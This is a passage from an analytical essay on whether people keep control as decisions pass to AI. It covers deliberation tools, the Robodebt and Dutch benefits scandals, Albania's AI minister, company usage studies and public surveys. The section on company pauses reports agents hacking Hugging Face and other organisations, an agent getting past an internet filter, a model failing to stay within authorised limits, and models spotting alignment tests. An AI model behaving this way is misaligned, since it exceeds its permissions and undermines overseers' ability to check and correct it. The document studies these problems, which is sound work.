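A minister who holds a document headed "what the people of this region want" can treat anyone who objects as an opponent of the people. Yet the same opinions could have produced a different document under a different rule for combining them. Suppose five people would rate two statements about a valley out of 7. Four would give statement A a 7, and the farmer who lives there would give it a 1. All five would give statement B a 5. Adding up the ratings favours A by 29 to 25, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person favours B. Choosing between these rules is a political decision, even if an engineer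 makes it. According to Tessler and colleagues, researchers explored both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) collects related criticisms. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that a system's training data and its method of combining opinions contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Revel and Pénigaud think such statements should guide people without binding them, and warn that governments could use the statements to justify decisions they have already made.

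Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise, approve or reject. A statement can also record that a group agrees about one thing and disagrees about another. This is a good answer as long as people can really reject the statements. In the experiments they could give a statement a low rating, but the machine wrote all the alternatives.

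Here people begin to lose control over which options they vote on, because the system has already discarded the statements it predicts they will dislike. If it predicts some people's preferences badly, perhaps because they write in a dialect it handles poorly, they may never see the statement they would have chosen. A council could reduce this problem by publishing the discarded statements and letting participants add their own. The council could also vote on the result and give its own reasons, so that residents who had not taken part would have someone to hold responsible.

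### AI delegates that vote

The Habermas Machine predicts people's votes to choose among drafts, but people still cast their own votes. An AI delegate, as in Alexander's parliament of personal AI representatives, would both predict its user's vote and cast it. It would need to correctly infer what its user wanted on questions she had never considered.

Gudiño-Rosero tested such predictions with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had compared pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted others more accurately than a rule that assumed everyone always preferred their own side's proposals. That rule is easy to beat, but the result suggests that the models learned something about people beyond their political orientation. In the losers' consent study,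 AI predicted interviewees' positions with 82 per cent accuracy after an interview on the same topics, but a delegate that accurate would still cast nearly one vote in five the wrong way.

Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a website where AI delegates deliberate in public. Each user talks to an AI agent, which keeps notes on her views. The agent can then join discussions without asking her, write an opinion in her name, and rank possible consensus statements. She can edit or withdraw what it has written at any time, and a weekly email shows her the action that seems most likely to misrepresent her. When their paper appeared in May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

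The agents' opinions were more alike when the agents had not consulted their users. On a scale where 1 means identical, those opinions had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make the agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the AI's own view of a topic was replacing the users' views. If so, thousands of delegates could have the same problem as the 1,001 voters who all asked one AI.

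Only 8 of the 91 people whose agent had submitted an opinion on the site ever revised one. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, and others may not have cared about an experiment with no consequences. But correcting an agent was also tedious. Changing its notes affected only what it wrote afterward, so users had to find and fix each earlier opinion themselves, which took more work the more opinions the agent had written.

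A user who leaves everything to her agent also misses the deliberation. Hearing a farmer explain what he would lose might change her mind about the valley, but the agent attends in her place and may never pass on what he said. The agent then takes her goals from old notes, or from its own assumptions where the notes have gaps.

By this stage, all four parts of steering are in doubt. The agent interprets her goals and makes the choice, she seldom checks it, and she can reverse a vote only if she finds out in time. She could keep more control by having the agent ask her before every important vote. But this would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save her, and she would have to trust it to recognise which votes were important.

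## Case reports: governments that gave decisions to machines

Governments have already let software make or shape decisions about people's income, and some of the results were bad enough to lead to official inquiries. Inquiries are good evidence of what happened inside an institution because they can force officials to hand over documents and testify. But governments hold them only after serious failures, so inquiries cannot show how often automation goes wrong.

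The two best-documented cases, from Australia and the Netherlands, show how an institution can lose its ability to check and reverse a machine's decisions. Both involved simple systems with less knowledge than the officials who used them, so the cases cannot show what a superior AI would do.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's government set out to recover money it believed it had overpaid to welfare recipients. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure.

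A person's benefits depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only her total earnings over a longer period, often a year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. She would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she correctly reported no income. The department asked people to explain such discrepancies. If they could not, it treated the average as their real income and sent them a debt notice.

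Officials used to investigate such discrepancies by hand, and could ask an employer for the missing details. Dropping that step let the department go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It also meant people had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old. The New Daily (2023) reported that the department wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

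Several people could have stopped this. In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission, found that the proposal had nevertheless misled the cabinet. People who received a notice could appeal to a tribunal, and in 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against his rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so most people with similar debts never learned that someone had successfully challenged one.

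The scheme ended only after legal aid lawyers challenged it in the Federal Court, which ruled it unlawful in 2019. The government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement the next year.

Finding out who was responsible took much longer. The commission issued 380 compulsory notices for information and documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard from 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, recommended referring several people for civil or criminal prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). She also accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme was illegal, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12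 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

Holmes could trace the decision because officials had written to each other about it. If an AI system had chosen the averaging method itself, it might have left no record of its reasons unless somebody had required one.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model, trained on past cases, to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

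An official could decide that a family with a high risk score had done nothing wrong. But Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official was not told why the model had given the family that score, which left her little basis for an independent judgement.

The consequences for families were severe because the tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A mother who had received €10,000 and failed to pay a few hundred euros of her share of the childcare costs could have to repay the full €10,000. When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they also sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it. None of this required an algorithm, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019.

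People outside the tax authority exposed the affair. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that many of her clients used the same childcare agency. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of those parents in 2017. Journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, although ministers often gave parliament incomplete answers.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, and resigned in January 2021. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the election, and he remained prime minister. The state could return the money, but some parents had already lost their homes.

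### The authorisation argument

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that greater accuracy would not be enough to make systems like these legitimate. Like Estlund, they hold that being better at deciding does not entitle anyone to decide, and they extend the point to efficiency and fairness. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar between who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy, expertise, efficiency and fairness concern only the last two, so none of them alone can make an automated decision legitimate.

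Their example is a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. You might manage his money far better than he does, and care about him, but that does not entitle you to take over his bank account.

The example is less convincing for public decisions. The friend can manage his own money, but somebody has to decide who receives a childcare allowance, and accuracy seems a good reason to prefer one decision-maker to another. Stone and Mittelstadt could agree that accuracy is a good reason for a legislature to choose a system, but still hold that the right to use the system would come from the legislature's choice.

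They find other sources of legitimacy inadequate for most important decisions. Consent requires a reasonable alternative, and someone who needs benefits cannot get them from a different government. Public approval is unreliable because people can be wrong about who is entitled to power, especially when software appears objective. Democratic authorisation does better because it gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Voters would not have to settle technical details. Parliament, for example, decides who may sell insurance and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, but it does not set each driver's premium.

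An agency also does not need new permission each time it buys software. Stone and Mittelstadt think it needs new permission when automation gives power to someone new, such as a contractor whose engineers settle a question of policy, or changes the power the agency already has.

Robodebt fits this argument but is a weak test of it. Australian law already allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions, and to recover real overpayments. It did not allow the department to treat an average as proof of what someone had earned. A system with everyone's true fortnightly income would have had a much stronger legal basis. Accuracy mattered to the scheme's legality because parliament had made benefits depend on actual earnings. A proper test of the argument would require an accurate system that nobody had authorised.

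The Dutch affair shows that authorisation does not guarantee justice. Parliament had passed the law, and the highest court had approved how harshly officials applied it. Stone and Mittelstadt say that democratic authorisation does not guarantee good outcomes. But the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory, so at least one part of the system was not authorised.

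The affair also shows a difficulty with leaving technical questions to experts, because anyone who designs a fraud model has to decide how many innocent families to investigate for each fraud it catches. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss the same trade-off in software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and note that reasonable people will disagree about it. If the law doesn't mention the trade-off, an engineer will probably settle it, as with the numbers that parliament left out of its energy plan.

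### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. It would now manage and award all public contracts, which Rama said would make the process "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025).

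Diella's legal position is much weaker than its title suggests. Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* cites analysts who said that the president's mandate gave Rama authority over Diella's "creation and functioning". Asked whether this was constitutional, the president stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported that the government had to use Rama's speaking time to present Diella to parliament, because the decree made the system part of his responsibilities. The avatar's recorded speech told members that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

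A constitution that doesn't say ministers must be human may still require ministers who can answer for what they do. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. Rama carries the political responsibility, but the government has never named a person who is legally responsible for the system's decisions, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own.

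Diella seems to have little real power over contracts. Rama has said that the government is giving it only the job of processing data quickly, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. In September 2026, a year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told its reporters that the project was "still in development" and that the technical specifications had only just been written. Diella is therefore very unlikely to have been awarding the country's contracts.

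In November Rama presented a new, centralised procurement model in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Businesses would no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid, because Diella would manage a file on each business (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). He also announced a second system, Gjoni. He said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually, "contrary to what was said at the beginning" (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

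That retreat is sensible, because a losing bidder has a strong reason to look for mistakes and may know the market better than any official. But the right to read every page will help the bidder only if the pages show why another bidder won.

Meanwhile, Diella has been useful as a chatbot. It can now handle 19 online services in response to spoken requests, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*. By the government's count, it has helped issue more than 160,000 documents since January 2025 (24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Few people would object to a machine that helps them fill in a form, since they can see whether they got the document they wanted.

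Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation was still under way in August. ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used Diella for corruption.

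Prosecutors also suspect that the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If they are right, the group understood that a rival's appeal was a real check on the agency, and even an AI that evaluated bids perfectly would not have protected him.

Rama argues that technology has no friends and accepts no coffee, which matters in what he calls a nation of cousins. His argument is about how Diella would use power, and by Stone and Mittelstadt's reasoning it cannot show that Diella should have any. For Diella to hold power rightfully, parliament would need to pass a law stating which decisions the system may take, what limits apply and how a bidder can appeal. A decree that puts an undefined system under the prime minister does little of this.

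A citizen who has had to pay bribes might find this too fussy, and prefer an honest machine to a corrupt official who was properly appointed. Stone and Mittelstadt leave some room for her view, accepting that using illegitimate power can be permissible, all things considered, as when apartheid South Africa enforced its laws against murder. But she would need good evidence that the machine was honest. Whoever controls its data and writes the tender requirements could still favour a relative, and the officials who ran the agency are now accused of rigging tenders.

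### Software that drafts the law

Robodebt applied a rule to individual people. AI that drafts rules could affect everyone the rules cover, and its mistakes might be harder to notice because no one would receive a wrong bill.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that rules only had to be "good enough". A presenter at a demonstration suggested that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

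People can still overrule the software at several points. Officials can rewrite the draft, and the White House reviews important rules before the public comments on them. The department must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the department hasn't adequately justified it. Congress can also repeal the rule.

Congress gave the power to write these rules to the department, not to Google. If officials decide what a rule should achieve and then work through the details, the department is using that power and Gemini is a writing tool. But a rule on rest for lorry drivers has to specify a number of hours, and that number affects road deaths and the price of freight. If a hurried official keeps whatever plausible number is in Gemini's draft, nobody with authority has really chosen it. Gemini could also write the reasons for the number afterwards, and a court might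 find them adequate.

The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In June it announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026.

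A system that suggests which laws to change helps to decide what the government considers, as well as how it words those laws. The cabinet authorised the system, but the country's highest authority is a council of seven hereditary rulers, and its Federal National Council is largely advisory. By Stone and Mittelstadt's standard of equal influence, the rulers cannot give an AI legitimacy that they lack themselves. Like Frederick the Great, they may also not know what their officials are doing, because the AI would both propose laws and measure how well they work.

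Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030 and has to bring its laws into line with the EU's. It has used AI to help translate and align them, according to *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026). This leaves less to decide than drafting a law from nothing, because the EU has already set the goals. But many EU laws are directives, which set goals and let each country choose how to meet them. An AI that copied another country's solution might meet the EU's requirements and still make a choice that Albanians would want to debate.

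The members of parliament who would hold that debate may soon have AI help too. Rama's government plans 83 assistants, each serving one member, and expected them to be working by the end of 2026. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants will record sessions, brief members on what they missed, suggest responses in debates and supply knowledge of EU law. A member who used one to assess a bill that another AI had helped draft would have little independent basis for objecting to the bill.

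The evidence is much thinner on AI-drafted law than on Robodebt. It consists mostly of official announcements and staff accounts, which show more about what governments intend than about what their systems have done.

### Which part of steering failed first

The table compares the cases on the four parts of steering. It uses the American programme as the example of AI-drafted law because that programme has the clearest formal checks.

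| Case | Setting goals | Choosing | Checking | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers wanted to recover overpayments | Officials chose the method and software applied it | Failed first, when officials set aside legal advice | Took about four years and a court case |
| Dutch benefits | Politicians wanted to stop fraud | A model picked families and officials decided their cases | Failed first, when reviewers could not see the reasons for a score | Took years, and some losses were permanent |
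| Diella | Rama promised honest tenders but left the system's task vague | People apparently still choose | Weakest part, because its role is unclear and its agency is under investigation | Easy so far, because little depends on it |
| US transport rules | Officials set the aim | Gemini proposes wording and details | Depends on how closely officials read the draft | Usually requires another rulemaking |

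In Australia and the Netherlands, people set the goals and kept the legal power to reverse the policy throughout. They went years without using that power because the information that should have prompted them was missing, hidden or ignored. The American programme might go wrong in a different order. Officials could first lose real control over the choice, if they accept details they never considered, and then find they don't know enough about the rule to check it.

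The two older systems also made mistakes that outsiders could understand. A lawyer needs only a calculator and some payslips to show why a yearly average can be wrong. A superior AI would probably make fewer mistakes, but they might be too hard to understand for the lawyers, journalists and tribunal members who eventually exposed these two schemes.

The same kind of AI could help the people who check these decisions. It could read 958,000 documents far faster than a royal commission, and might find neglected legal advice before the first debt notice went out. But in Robodebt, the department's own lawyers had given that advice before the scheme began. A better-informed adviser would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on the warning, or the people receiving the notices had been able to read it.

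## Usage records: what users and AI companies now delegate

The Australian and Dutch inquiries began after something had gone badly wrong. Usage records also cover ordinary use, because AI companies log what people ask their systems to do, and some now measure how much of their own research those systems carry out. The companies hold these records, so outsiders depend on what a company chooses to publish about its own product or show to someone it has given access.

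### The decisions people bring to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation might disempower the user. By their definition, an AI disempowers a person to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values.

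Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife when she normally wouldn't. Or she might ask it to write her public comment on the plan because she is short of time, and submit one that misstates her position.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers measured the potential for each kind of harm. One Claude model discarded conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as technical help, and another graded the rest. If a user regularly asked Claude to make significant decisions, the potential for distorted actions was moderate. If she handed over many decisions in different parts of her life, it was severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

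| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that could severely distort someone's beliefs. The moderate cases matter more to whether people keep deciding humanity's future, because they include people who routinely let Claude decide things that are important to them. The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

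Claude seldom had to push people to defer to it. They asked it "what should I do" or "am I wrong", and usually accepted the answer. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations and had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never tell it.

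### What the ratings reward

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's judgement against their own values. But users who had come to believe something false still rated those conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

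A company that judged its product by these ratings would therefore miss some of the harm. It might also make the problem worse, because developers train AI partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, software that predicts which answers people will like. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to invite too much deference, and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. In this test, picking answers this way did not much raise or lower the share that were disempowering.

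Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, which left personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

### A company grading its own product

Anthropic supplied the conversations, the models that graded them and two of the four authors. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, came from outside the company and also co-wrote the main paper on gradual disempowerment, so they had reason to look hard for a problem. The researchers published their grading instructions, so other companies could run the same test. Outsiders cannot repeat it on the same conversations because Anthropic cannot release them without violating users' privacy.

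The paper's check on the model's grading is weaker than it appears. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, and a grader that always answered "mild" would be that close on every conversation except the severe ones. The paper warns against treating its rates as precise.

Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of what steering involves. Under it, deference is not disempowering as long as a person's beliefs stay accurate and what is done for her matches her values. A perfectly aligned AI could therefore make every decision in a country without disempowering anyone, even if citizens could not check or reverse those decisions. So even a disempowerment rate of zero would not show that people were in control.

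### The research that Claude leads

AI companies are among the first institutions where AI does much of the analysis and planning. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

"Leads" refers to Anthropic's automation level AL4, at which Claude takes the lead on a piece of work and people supervise it. The index does not show how closely they supervise. AL4 is a stricter measure than the share of code that Claude writes, which was already above 80 per cent in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

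Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A percentage of research is also hard to interpret, because tasks differ greatly in importance. If Claude leads 26 of a project's 100 tasks, people are still running the project if those 26 are routine experiments, but Claude may be running much of it if they include choosing which experiments to do. The increase since February is more informative than the 26 per cent, if Anthropic applied the same standard in both months.

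### METR's estimate

Until recently, outsiders had little to check such figures against. In January, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence on automated AI research depended on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

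Anthropic then gave METR much more access. The company has set a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in August it had not reached that point and invited METR to examine the claim. METR spent 11 weeks investigating and saw test scores for three unreleased Anthropic models.

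METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

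Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's main reservations. The index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a finding of faster progress might please investors even if it worried others.

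In informal polls, employees estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a company does not speed up as much as its individual workers do. If employees can misjudge their own productivity this badly, managers cannot find out how much the company depends on AI just by asking them.

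It is also unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks it has. METR's range for the speed-up runs from well below a doubling to well above it, and AI accounts for only part of the speed-up, so the answer depends partly on how it is counted. Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the evidence and decides when the extra safeguards are due.

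Mowshowitz also points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models. A legislator who judges AI by the products on sale may therefore be several months behind.

### When the work outpaces review

People still direct this research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that human researchers remain in control and use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but said that "people still set our research priorities".

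Setting priorities leaves many decisions open, as parliament's instruction to find the cheapest energy plan did. If a research director asks for a model that is better at long tasks, someone or something still has to choose hundreds of experiments, decide which results to believe and drop the approaches that seem to be failing. Anthropic has tested AI on one of these decisions, choosing the next step. According to a secondhand summary by gentic.news, Anthropic's best model chose better than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If that is right, a director who cared only about speed would soon have little reason to leave that choice to people.

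Checking is under more immediate pressure. By June, human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The Next Web describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one stage of a process helps only until the other stages hold everything up. Suppose a change takes four days to write and one day to review. If AI cuts the writing time to almost nothing, the work goes about five times faster. As long as a person spends a day reviewing each change, it can't go any faster, so any further gain has to come from reviewing less carefully or letting AI do the reviewing.

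METR's *Notes* record that Anthropic's contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. If total review time hasn't changed, each line gets an eighth as much of it as before. Automatic tests can make up for some of the lost review, but in March METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

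More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This suggests that people were paying attention. But an intervention might mean rejecting a bad research idea or just restarting a crashed program. If the figure falls next year, that could mean the agents have improved or that people have stopped checking their work.

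Some programmers already dislike working without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they would have to do part of the work without AI. They may still be able to work that way, but a company whose staff would rather not will find it harder to switch the AI off.

### Apollo's warning about handoff

Apollo Research has warned for some time that the most important delegation may happen where the public cannot see it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else does. In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research said it would concentrate on "AI Handoff", the process by which people hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems. On 23 November it published *Handoff at Frontier AI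 Companies: Policymakers Need Visibility Today*.

Handoff can be hard to see even from inside a company. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes between trusting AI systems with enough power to take over and letting them make the important decisions. In the second case, people might still get their way if they objected, but in practice "the AIs call the shots and the humans nod along". People keep all the formal authority, and managers still sign every decision.

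A company's records might look the same before and after such a change. If managers approve 99 of every 100 proposals from an AI, that could mean the proposals are excellent or that nobody is reading them. The company could check by occasionally planting deliberately bad proposals, as researchers planted errors in advice to physicians, and counting how many the managers approve. Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's intervention figure measures how often people approve bad proposals.

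A contributor to the discussion of *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people's reviews of AI work may still sound competent long after the reviewers have lost the ability to do such work themselves. While the AI performs well, nothing reveals the loss, and keeping people in practice looks like a waste of money.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees of the main Western AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

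### Times when companies said no

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. The first pauses followed an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

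On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

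Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, when it said its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

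OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

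OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI therefore shelved the model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

These refusals were real, because the companies gave up time in a race they badly want to win, while AI was doing more of their work than ever before. People at OpenAI and Anthropic could evidently still reverse a decision when they saw a reason to, though they may also have acted under pressure. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

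The problems behind these refusals were also relatively easy to recognise. An agent had broken into another organisation's computers, got past a filter or failed a test of whether it followed instructions. An AI that stayed within its limits but gradually steered research towards its own idea of a promising direction would do none of these things. Tests may also catch less in future. In November METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often by noticing that the situation looks fake.

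Pausing AI use also becomes harder as companies delegate more. If Anthropic had stopped using Claude in February, it would have had to find people to lead less than 1 per cent of its research, compared with about a quarter if it had stopped in August.

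## Surveys: what the public would accept

AI companies can decide for themselves how much of their research to hand to AI. But giving AI a share in government would affect everyone, and pollsters have asked the public about it since at least 2019. The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

### Whether AI would decide better than politicians

In a 2019 poll by Spain's IE University, one in four Europeans said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country (*One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*). For *European Tech Insights 2021*, the university asked people how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an algorithm that would use their data "to maximise your interests". Of the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour, though only 16 per cent were strongly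 in favour. Support ranged from 66 per cent in Spain to 31 per cent in Britain. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents liked the idea and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. The sample was 2,769 people in 11 countries, according to NBC Washington, or about 250 per country.

The second question was very different, so support probably did not double in two years. It combined AI lawmakers with a cut in the number of politicians, which can be popular by itself. In 2020 nearly 70 per cent of Italian voters approved a plan to shrink their parliament by more than a third. The question also included an assurance that the AI would serve people's interests, which is the hardest thing to establish about a real AI.

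The best recent figures come from Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. *How the World Lives with AI*, its report on the 2025 surveys, found that 58 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but only 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than those representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports 58 per cent agreement on a similar question about local representatives. The lower figure seems safer, because 36.6 per cent agreed in the ninth round, which surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries.

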